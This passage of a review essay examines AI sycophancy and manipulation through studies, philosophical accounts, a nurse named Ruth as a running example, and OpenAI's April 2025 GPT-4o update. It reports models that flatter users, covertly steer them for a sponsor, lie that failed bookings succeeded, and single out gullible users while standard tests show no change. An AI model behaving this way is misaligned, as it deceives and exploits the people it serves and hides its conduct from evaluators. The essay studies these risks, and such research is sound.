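| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In their figures, however, the reasoning trace produced an equally large gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers. People shown the trace accepted more answers of both kinds, while those shown the two-sided explanation accepted fewer wrong ones. The two-sided explanation is therefore better when following bad advice would be seriously harmful, as it would be for someone deciding whether to resign. With 25 people in each group, though, the differences in how many wrong answers people accepted amount to only a few judgements.

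A two-sided explanation might help Ruth by raising a drawback she had not thought of. None of these experiments included an explanation of how an assistant's knowledge of its user had shaped an answer. Google's button for regenerating an answer without personal data comes closer to providing one, because a user can compare the two versions, much as participants did with the controls in Chen and colleagues' study.

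Assistants can also show how unsure they are. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step in its reasoning, or shading on individual words. The shading showed how improbable the model had found each word:

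uncertainty of a word = 1 − probability the model gave it

Shaded words made people agree with the AI more. Scores for each reasoning step did not, but people who saw them did less checking elsewhere, such as searching the web. No version reliably improved the accuracy of people's answers, perhaps because the scores were a poor measure of whether the AI was right. A model can split probability between two words that mean the same thing, and it can assign high probability to the words of a false claim. Detailed scores may still give people the impression that somebody has already checked the answer.

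Disclaimers have a similarly mixed record. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 400-participant trial of three measures: a permanent disclaimer, highlighted uncertainty, and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), such measures often slow users down as well.

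### Warning people about flattery

A warning about sycophancy addresses the assistant's manner rather than its accuracy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Above the chat, participants saw either no message, a statement that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or the same warning with an added statement that this could harm their relationships and wellbeing.

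Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their stated likelihood of using it again (d = −0.15 and −0.11). The warnings did not reliably change how much people thought they were in the right or whether they intended to repair the relationship. They also did not make people feel less understood by the chatbot, and feeling understood may be how the flattery worked.

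The null result is less firm than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had decided in advance that a change of 0.15 standard deviations would matter. The confidence intervals for people's belief that they were in the right include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so the warnings might have had a small useful effect. Even so, the warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than they changed its influence on them. If people's lower intention to return led them to use the chatbot less, a warning might reduce dependence without making them more critical of the answers they still read.

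### Exposing manipulation during a conversation

More specific warnings have had a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) designed an interface, DISARM, that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation. They tested it on a non-personalised agent with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering users towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money.

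After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns the user that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the tactic's name, how it may work and the aim it may serve. A summary shows how many replies have used such tactics. An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat, but people who tried it found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it.

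Smith and colleagues had 488 people ask this agent for advice, about half of them with DISARM. Before and after, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a statement on their topic was. Without DISARM, they moved 15.3 points towards the view the agent was promoting, and with it they moved 3.3 points. The reduction was:

1 − 3.3 ÷ 15.3 = 0.78, or 78 per cent

The effect on choices is less certain, because participants made no real decisions. Those with DISARM were less inclined to act on the advice (d = −0.52), but this effect was smaller than the drop in how ethical they thought the agent was (d = −0.85). Most did not confront the agent, and 40 per cent of their messages showed no resistance. Fewer than 5 per cent challenged its motives.

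DISARM also had help that no ordinary user would have. Before each reply, the agent wrote a plan naming its tactic and aim, and the interface used that plan to produce the tags. The researchers tried having a language model detect tactics from the text alone and compared its labels with their own, using kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

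The model's agreement with the researchers, measured by kappa, was between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the researchers reached only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other. A version for commercial assistants would therefore mislabel many replies, so people might ignore honest advice or assume an untagged reply is safe.

No participant used DISARM with an honest agent, so the experiment cannot show whether the tags made trust more accurate or simply lowered it. Simply lowering trust would still look like success here, because every participant was talking to a manipulative agent. There is some reason for concern, because after the researchers revealed the agent's aim, participants in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start.

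DISARM may have worked better than the sycophancy banner because it pointed to particular phrases and named a motive. But the experiments also differed in what people discussed. Participants in the DISARM conversations held weak or uncertain beliefs about the topics, while the people who saw the banner were being told they had been right in a quarrel of their own. An assistant that agrees with a user because training rewarded agreeable answers may also have no hidden motive for an interface to reveal.

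## How sycophantic conformity differs from manipulation

The agent in the DISARM experiment had a hidden aim, whereas the chatbot behind the sycophancy warnings had instructions only to take the user's side. Both can leave someone with a false belief, but somebody else chose that belief in the first case, while the user brought it to the conversation in the second. Whether only the first case counts as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, which philosophers dispute.

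### What an assistant can agree with

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, divide sycophancy into three types:

- Informational sycophancy concerns facts. A user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the assistant confirms it.
- Cognitive sycophancy concerns interpretations and judgements. A user who has failed an exam concludes that their whole future is ruined, and the assistant says they are probably right.
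- Affective sycophancy concerns emotions. A user is furious with a colleague, and the assistant replies that anyone would be, which may make the anger worse.

Informational sycophancy is the easiest to test. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compares the user's claim (c) with the model's answer (y) and the correct answer (y*):

sycophantic agreement: y = c, but c ≠ y*

genuine agreement: y = c, and c = y*

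The test uses only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has expressed an opinion. Otherwise, a model that didn't know the capital of Australia would look sycophantic. Ruth's question about leaving nursing has no correct answer y*, so someone has to judge how much agreement the facts support.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model's praise and agreement can each occur without the other. An assistant could call Ruth unusually perceptive and then advise her to stay in a job she wants to leave. Praise can therefore help change someone's mind, which plain agreement cannot do.

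Du and colleagues hypothesise that sycophancy does more harm when it is personalised. In their example, a user plans to put all their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. The reply "That's a great idea" offers some support, but a reply that also mentions the user's expertise in finance and their past conversations could make them much more confident. Du and colleagues hypothesise that the harm is smaller if the assistant also asks users to explain their reasoning or consider alternatives. They report no experiment testing either hypothesis.

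### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. On this account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. Some weaknesses are common, such as a tendency to follow the crowd. Others belong to one person, such as money trouble or a particular fear, and personal data can reveal them. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by thinking about what affected the decision.

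Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are usually open. A persuader offers reasons the other person can weigh, and a coercer leaves them only one reasonable option. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, because planting a false belief is a covert way to influence someone. But a manipulator can also work on desires and emotions without lying.

The main objection is that some manipulation is obvious. If Ruth's ward manager sulked whenever she mentioned teaching, Ruth would know what the manager was doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide the strategy. This may be true of some guilt trips, but a teenager who nags a parent for a phone isn't trying to hide anything.

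Susser and colleagues also argue that the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous. If that is right, researchers who find manipulation would still have to test whether it reduced autonomy.

### Manipulation as a misuse of reason

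Other accounts focus on how manipulation affects the person's reasoning. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) reviews them in detail.

The simplest account of manipulation is that it bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal messages but leaves out guilt trips, which work partly through the victim's own deliberation. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, but that would include dressing well for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

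The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues instead that manipulators make use of a person's reason. A manipulator interferes with a person's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, so that the person does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. Trickery accounts similarly hold that a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion, such as undeserved guilt. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential, but argues that it fails.

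Nagging and emotional blackmail are hard to explain as trickery, because they make refusing more unpleasant without necessarily misleading anyone. Some philosophers therefore count pressure as a second form of manipulation. Robert Noggle tries to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty state of mind or weakness of will (akrasia).

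Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence. On his view, people manipulate when they influence someone without caring whether their method shows that person reasons to do what the manipulator wants. This account is easier to apply to AI than most accounts of manipulation, because a system can fit it without having a plan.

### Four criteria for AI systems

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, focus on manipulation that an AI system's designers did not intend. They describe it in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and raise problems with each.

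An incentive exists when influencing a person increases the reward a system receives in training. Carroll and colleagues use causal diagrams to look for incentives. For an assistant that learns from ratings, a simple diagram would be:

assistant's reply → user's state of mind → user's rating → reward

The model's reply affects the user's state of mind, which in turn affects the reward, so training gives the model an incentive to change that state. Adding a separate reward for accuracy would give the model another way to earn reward, but it would not remove this incentive. The incentive does not guarantee manipulation, since the model may have too little data or ability to exploit it.

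Carroll and colleagues hold that a system has intent, whether or not it is conscious, if its behaviour can be understood as part of a reasoning or planning process directed at some objective. One possible test is whether the system adapts when its actions start to have different effects. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) interprets the law's reference to "purposefully" manipulative techniques in a similar way, arguing that intent distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident and need not involve human-like planning.

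Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, but they see no general answer to how much a person must fail to understand before the system's behaviour counts as covert. Few users know how a language model works, so a standard that counted any gap in understanding would make almost every reply covert.

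Judging whether an AI has harmed someone requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. People change their minds without AI, and some of the changes an AI causes are welcome, as when a student asks for help to learn more mathematics. True statements can also cause harm. Carroll and colleagues note that someone could keep a traveller off a plane by telling them about recent crashes that really happened.

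### Four replies to Ruth

Suppose Ruth writes that she is going to resign tomorrow and asks whether she is right. She has savings for two months and no place yet on a teacher-training course. Four assistants with the same information might give these replies:

- Honest disagreement: "I'd wait. You have no training place and only two months' savings, so apply first and give notice once you have an offer."
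- Sycophantic agreement: "You're right. You've given that ward more than enough, and you know yourself best."
- Flattery to keep her talking: "Hardly anyone thinks about this as deeply as you do, and I doubt your colleagues see it. Tell me about tonight's shift."
- Covert steering: "You're a born teacher. BrightPath's course is the natural next step for a nurse, and places are going fast."

The developer trained the second assistant on users' ratings and the third on conversation length. BrightPath, an invented company, pays commission to the operator of the fourth, who instructed the assistant to recommend BrightPath's course without mentioning the commission. The course has plenty of places.

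| Account | Honest disagreement | Sycophantic agreement | Flattery to keep her talking | Covert steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Doubtful, as no one intends to change her decision | Yes, if a learned aim counts as an intention | Yes |
| Trickery | No | Creates false confidence, perhaps without trying to | Yes, if the praise is unfounded | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | Slight | Yes, from the false shortage |
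| Carelessness about reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incentive | Depends on whether training rewarded good advice | Better ratings | Longer conversations | Commission for the operator |
| Intent | To change her mind, openly | Doubtful | Likely, if the pattern is systematic | Yes, from the operator |
| Covertness | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Possible harm | A missed opportunity, if the advice is wrong | Lost income | Lost sleep, or less time with friends | An unsuitable course |

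The honest reply is meant to influence Ruth and could be bad advice, but it isn't manipulative because she can check both reasons and reject them. Harm alone therefore doesn't distinguish manipulation from ordinary mistakes.

The accounts disagree most about sycophantic agreement. It leaves Ruth more confident than the facts justify, as a trickster might. But the hidden-influence account requires that someone intend to influence her decision, and this assistant would have supported whatever she had decided. Klenk's account is the most likely to count the reply as manipulation, because the assistant's agreement did not depend on whether she had good reasons to resign.

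In the third reply, Ruth can see that the assistant is praising her, but not why. This fits the definition of manipulation used by Smith and colleagues, in which an AI covertly steers someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. The assistant's objective is about how Ruth spends her evening, not what she decides about her career. Its remark about her colleagues also makes them seem less able to help her.

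The fourth reply is manipulation on every account, but the manipulator is arguably the operator. Carroll and colleagues set aside cases in which people use AI to manipulate others. The model may be following an instruction rather than a learned incentive to sell courses. If the operator disclosed the commission and dropped the false shortage, Ruth could treat the recommendation as an advertisement.

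### Changing only the user's opinion

It can help to tell these replies apart if the assistant is given the same facts twice, with Ruth saying she wants to resign the first time and stay the second. An assistant that is conforming will change its advice to match her preference, while one that is steering her will recommend the same choice both times. Wang and colleagues ran a version of this test by reversing the preferences in their invented profiles, and nearly all the answers switched sides.

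A model's answers vary, so each version needs many runs:

opinion-following = share advising her to resign when she wants to resign − share advising it when she wants to stay

If an assistant advises Ruth to resign in 85 of 100 runs when she wants to leave and in 15 of 100 when she wants to stay, the difference is 70 percentage points. If it recommends the BrightPath course in 90 of 100 runs in both cases, the difference for that recommendation is zero.

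A low score does not prove that an assistant is steering, because an honest assistant might also give the same advice both times. Ruth's savings don't grow when she changes her mind. Two further changes help to separate honest advice from steering:

| What changes | Honest disagreement | Sycophantic agreement | Flattery to keep her talking | Covert steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ruth's opinion | Advice mostly stays the same | Advice follows her | Praise adapts, invitation to talk stays | Course stays the same |
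| Only the facts: she now has a funded training place | Advice changes | Agreement stays the same | Invitation stays the same | Course stays the same |
| Only the sponsor: another company pays | No change | No change | No change | Course changes |

Ruth could try the first two changes herself, but only someone with access to the assistant's instructions or training could make the third.

The test is an aid to judgement and has several weaknesses. Ruth's opinion is sometimes evidence that a good adviser should give some weight, since wanting to teach is a good reason to become a teacher. A steering assistant could also adapt its argument to her opinion, presenting BrightPath as a way out if she wants to leave nursing and as an evening course if she wants to stay. A tester who looks only at whether the assistant agreed with her could easily miss that it was steering her towards BrightPath in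 both cases.

A friendly manner can hide a fixed position. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model argues from how it manages the conversation. In its experiment on spoken conversations about feminism, GPT-4o was sycophantic in almost every conversation, yet people's opinions moved towards the stance the researchers had assigned to the model. Opinions also became more pro-feminist when the model had no assigned stance, so an assistant can push people one way without a sponsor or an instruction to do so.

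### Whether agreement needs an aim of its own

Those who separate conformity from manipulation can point out that nobody is steering Ruth towards a particular view. Du and colleagues contrast AI sycophancy with human flattery, which people use to win promotions, favours or influence. A skilled flatterer may turn the conversation to a subject that invites a compliment, whereas a chatbot mostly agrees with views the user has already expressed. Du and colleagues attribute this to the model's training and design rather than to self-interest.

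Manipulation and sycophancy also need different remedies. Ruth could give less weight to the BrightPath recommendation if she knew about the commission. A sycophantic assistant has no sponsor to disclose, so the developer would have to change how the model responds.

But flattery is also a standard tool of manipulation. Charming someone into wanting to please is the first tactic in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of examples, and flattery is among the 17 manipulative tactics DISARM could label. People can also manipulate without a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne imagines Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend to. Marcia Baron argues that wanting something from a person and being reckless about how one gets it is enough for manipulation.

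Training for approval could give a model the equivalent of that want. Carroll and colleagues argue that, without constraints, a model trained on human approval probably has an incentive to obtain it by any available means. Philosophers disagree about whether a system with such an incentive can manipulate. Some might drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, while others might keep it and conclude that such systems never manipulate. Still others take positions in between, saying that AI can manipulate in a looser sense, or that its influence is manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent it.

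Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate two things the assistant might aim for, a particular career decision by Ruth and a good rating from her. An assistant trained on approval may aim only for the rating, and support her resignation because support tends to earn a good one. If agreement were the only behaviour this training produced, calling it manipulation would add little to calling it sycophancy. But if the same training also produced lies, or advice that went against what users wanted, whenever those earned better ratings, agreement would look like one of several methods of getting good ratings.

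### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial assistant began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started a two-day release of an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

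OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if several reward signals score them highly. These signals reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

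A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × user-feedback score

Suppose a frank answer has a primary score of 0.8 and a feedback score of 0.4, and a flattering answer has scores of 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If the weight rises to 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The higher weight alone reverses the result, without anyone deciding to reward flattery.

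The update also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may all have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It said memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Jain and colleagues later found that memory profiles increased agreement in several other models, though not in all of them.

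Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users, which it later described as "the wrong call". The user trial measured things such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage. A model trained partly on thumbs-up ratings could be expected to do well on such measures, even if its advice was bad.

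OpenAI's description of the update fits conformity better than covert steering. The model reinforced users' existing doubts and anger, and OpenAI does not suggest that it had a preferred outcome for them. The model also urged impulsive actions, which goes further than agreeing with an opinion, but the impulses may have been the users' own.

GPT-4o's sycophancy might qualify as manipulation if designers' lack of care is enough, even though OpenAI did not intend the result. The new thumbs-up reward signal gave the model an incentive to please users. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had not included it in the tests that could delay a release. The evidence is limited because it comes from OpenAI's own account, and several changes happened at once, so it is hard to tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

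OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a model's release, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised more personalisation, including a choice of personalities and ways to give feedback during a conversation, but such feedback can train an assistant to flatter.

### Models that learned whom to mislead

Five months before the update, an experiment had shown how training on user feedback could produce more than agreement. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users. The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

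- Therapy: the user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal.
- Booking: the user asks for a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error.
- Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- Politics: the user asks a question that reveals their political views.

The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers did not take a single number from the model playing the user. They used the probability it gave to each score:

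rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had clicked thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO resembles DPO but does not need pairs of answers to the same question, so it suits the feedback companies collect from such buttons. The updated model held new conversations, and they repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

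Harmful, severe forms of sycophancy appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the model encouraged users to do what they wanted and sometimes explained how. In the political setting, it strongly agreed even with extreme views.

In the booking setting, the same kind of training led the model to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or to try to talk users out of the trip, rather than agree with them. In one example, it asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather. A conforming assistant would have supported the trip because the user wanted a ticket, but this one argued against it because users gave poor ratings when they heard about the booking error. In the advice setting, the model left out the risks of harmful actions, which greatly increased how often simulated users took them. The results support the view that agreement can be one of several ways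 to earn approval.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by assuming that most users would not reward harmful encouragement. They called those who would "gameable"; the rest preferred sound advice. Gameable users' profiles suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described people who made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to treat the others appropriately. It could do this even if the profiles did not describe anyone as gullible, because it could learn from other differences between them.

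The opinion-change test could miss this behaviour. Suppose two profiles of Ruth list the same savings, job and wish to resign tomorrow, but in one she questions advice and in the other she trusts the assistant completely. If the assistant encourages only the trusting Ruth to resign, the difference cannot come from her opinion or her circumstances. To detect this, a tester would have to vary only how easily the user is swayed.

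This is much closer to manipulation than the GPT-4o update is. The model systematically exploited a particular vulnerability, as in Susser and colleagues' account, because it had an incentive to. Users would have had trouble noticing because each saw only their own conversation.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason in text that users would not see. The model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. The researchers caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer, so it is weak evidence of intent.

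Common safeguards had limited success. Adding safety examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and learned to discourage bookings instead, which was harder to detect.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change after training. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. Average scores are a poor way to find such behaviour, because a model that misleads 20 users in 1,000 and treats the other 980 well will look almost unchanged on average.

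The experiment shows that this kind of targeting can emerge, but not how common it is. The researchers chose the 2 per cent figure, and it does not estimate how many real people are vulnerable. The booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting who took the harmful action had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The profiles also made people's weaknesses easier to recognise than a few scattered memories might. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to Llama.

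Experiments with real people support part of the result. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings also made false claims about products. Both experiments studied deception in general and did not test whether a model singles out susceptible people.

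Williams and colleagues trained one model for all users, so it had to learn from their profiles which ones to treat differently. They expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separately trained model. Such a model would not need clues about who was susceptible, because all its feedback would come from one person. PRISM-X found that training on people's own choices made models more sycophantic, but it did not test for deception or for advice that exploited a participant's weaknesses.

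## What agreeable assistants do to beliefs, choices and relationships

A stored profile can make a model agree with its user more often. Researchers study how such agreement affects people by comparing participants given an agreeable assistant with participants given a different one. In the main experiments, the assistants had no stored profile or memory of earlier sessions and knew only what participants told them during the conversation. The results therefore apply to personalised assistants only as far as personalisation makes them more agreeable.

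### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions. In one of these, the writer considered copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Their measure counts only answers that take a clear side:

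action endorsement rate = answers that clearly approve ÷ (answers that clearly approve + answers that clearly do not)

In the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, human answers to the advice requests, taken from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, agreed with the user 39 per cent of the time. The models' average was about 87 per cent, more than twice the human rate. The reported "48% higher" is a difference in percentage points; a relative increase of 48 per cent would give only 58 per cent. According to The Decoder, the least agreeable model was 38 points above the human rate and the most agreeable was 55 points above it.

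The models sided with the writer on 51 per cent of the Reddit posts. The researchers had picked only posts that the forum condemned, so the equivalent human figure is zero.

When models gave a clear verdict on the harmful actions, they approved 47 per cent of the time. The typical model gave a clear verdict on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, or 22 per cent, so roughly one answer in ten explicitly approved of the action. The true level of encouragement may be higher, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral answer as approval.

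### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read one reply that either justified or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a model set either to endorse or to disapprove of what they had done.

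Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic reply.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
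| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they had more information about the conflict than the model had. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view.

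The two kinds of reply had different effects in these experiments, but the results don't show which kind changed people's minds. In the real conflicts, people's belief that they were right averaged about 4.2 after a critical conversation and 5.2 after a sycophantic one. The sycophantic model may have raised that belief, the critical model may have lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they had no group that talked to a neutral model or to no model, and they acknowledge the lack of a neutral baseline.

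Giving the reply a warm, human-like tone or telling participants that a person had written it made no detectable difference to how right they felt or whether they wanted to make amends. Participants trusted the adviser more and rated the advice as better when told it came from a person, but the advice influenced them about equally either way. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected, and participants often described sycophantic models as objective or fair.

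The "dependence" in the paper's title refers mainly to one rating, given after a single interaction, of how likely participants were to return to the same adviser with similar questions. In the real conflicts, this rating was 0.61 points higher for the sycophantic model, and ratings of its ability and integrity were each a little under half a point higher. The researchers did not check whether participants came back, missed the model or became worse at settling quarrels without it. The experiment shows that people liked and trusted a model that took their side, which could lead to dependence but does not show a lasting need for the model.

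### Three weeks of agreeable advice

Some of the same researchers later added the missing comparisons in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Their five experiments, with 3,075 people, used three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views. The neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second pass through the model removed any remaining validating language. The challenging version questioned the user's reasoning and offered counterarguments.

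In the longest experiment, 1,364 US adults spent three weeks with either one of these versions or no AI. Those with an assistant held up to 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's behaviour was questionable, so uncritical support could do harm. The assistant retained no memory of earlier conversations.

People in every group still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than the AI, but the preference was weaker among those with the sycophantic assistant. The gap between how inclined they were to consult people and how inclined they were to consult the AI was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). This difference appeared early and lasted throughout the experiment. People with the sycophantic assistant also reported stronger intentions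 to act on its advice.

The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on the other three primary outcomes, which were how well understood people felt by other humans, their intellectual humility, and how favourably they rated themselves against the average person. People with the sycophantic assistant were also no more certain of their views than the neutral group, although they were more certain than people whose assistant had challenged them.

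Satisfaction with social life was slightly lower in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20), while time spent with other people did not differ detectably. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an assistant that understands people without effort makes friends seem less understanding by comparison. People felt more understood by humans than by the AI by 0.56 points in the neutral group, but by only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. A smaller difference was associated with lower satisfaction, but this is only a correlation because the researchers randomised the assistant, not how understood people felt.

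The figures compare the averages of two groups, so they do not show that satisfaction fell from week to week. They also do not show whether the sycophantic assistant lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. A comparison with the group without AI could have settled this, but that group completed only the first and last surveys, and satisfaction was measured only in the weekly ones.

The "more effortful" part of the title comes from a different experiment, in which 592 people had one conversation about a personal problem. Afterwards, they predicted how much effort it would take to make a particular friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. People who had the sycophantic conversation predicted slightly more effort than those who had the neutral one (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). If Ruth felt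 this way after complaining to her assistant about the ward, she might not bother to ring a friend. But the researchers did not observe later conversations with friends, so the experiment does not show whether these took more effort.

A further experiment with 1,099 people tested whether sycophancy turns users against the other person in a conflict. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral version, and were no less likely to consider that person's perspective. This makes it more plausible that some of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from criticism causing people to doubt themselves, but does not prove it, because people can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

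Of the reactions measured after each conversation, only feeling understood by the assistant grew over the three weeks, even though the assistant had no memory. Similarly, in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, a friendly manner made the model seem personalised to people when it kept no record of them. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that memory could strengthen the effects on relationships, but they did not test this.

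The researchers also let 500 people talk briefly to all three versions, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Why sycophantic advice can bring people closer together

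In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a study of 1,510 US adults, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that investors' choices moved closer together when an assistant told cautious investors to be cautious and bold ones to be bold. Such advice might be expected to move their choices further apart.

Each participant completed ten of 30 tasks. Some had correct answers, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on the participant's preferences, such as how much money to give a stranger, or how to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a fund of shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then decided alone, and in others they talked for about three minutes to an assistant running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The suggested opening message mentioned their leaning, and the assistant had no other information about them except what they wrote.

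One version of the assistant resembled ordinary ChatGPT. The other had an added instruction to help participants feel confident in the choice they were already leaning towards and their reasons for it. On average, 62 per cent of the points raised by the ordinary version supported that choice, and the added instruction increased this to 77 per cent.

To compare tasks with different units, Conlon and Schwardmann measured every choice in standard deviations. They then calculated how the assistant changed the gap between people leaning towards a higher answer and people leaning towards a lower one:

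change in gap = effect on those leaning high − effect on those leaning low

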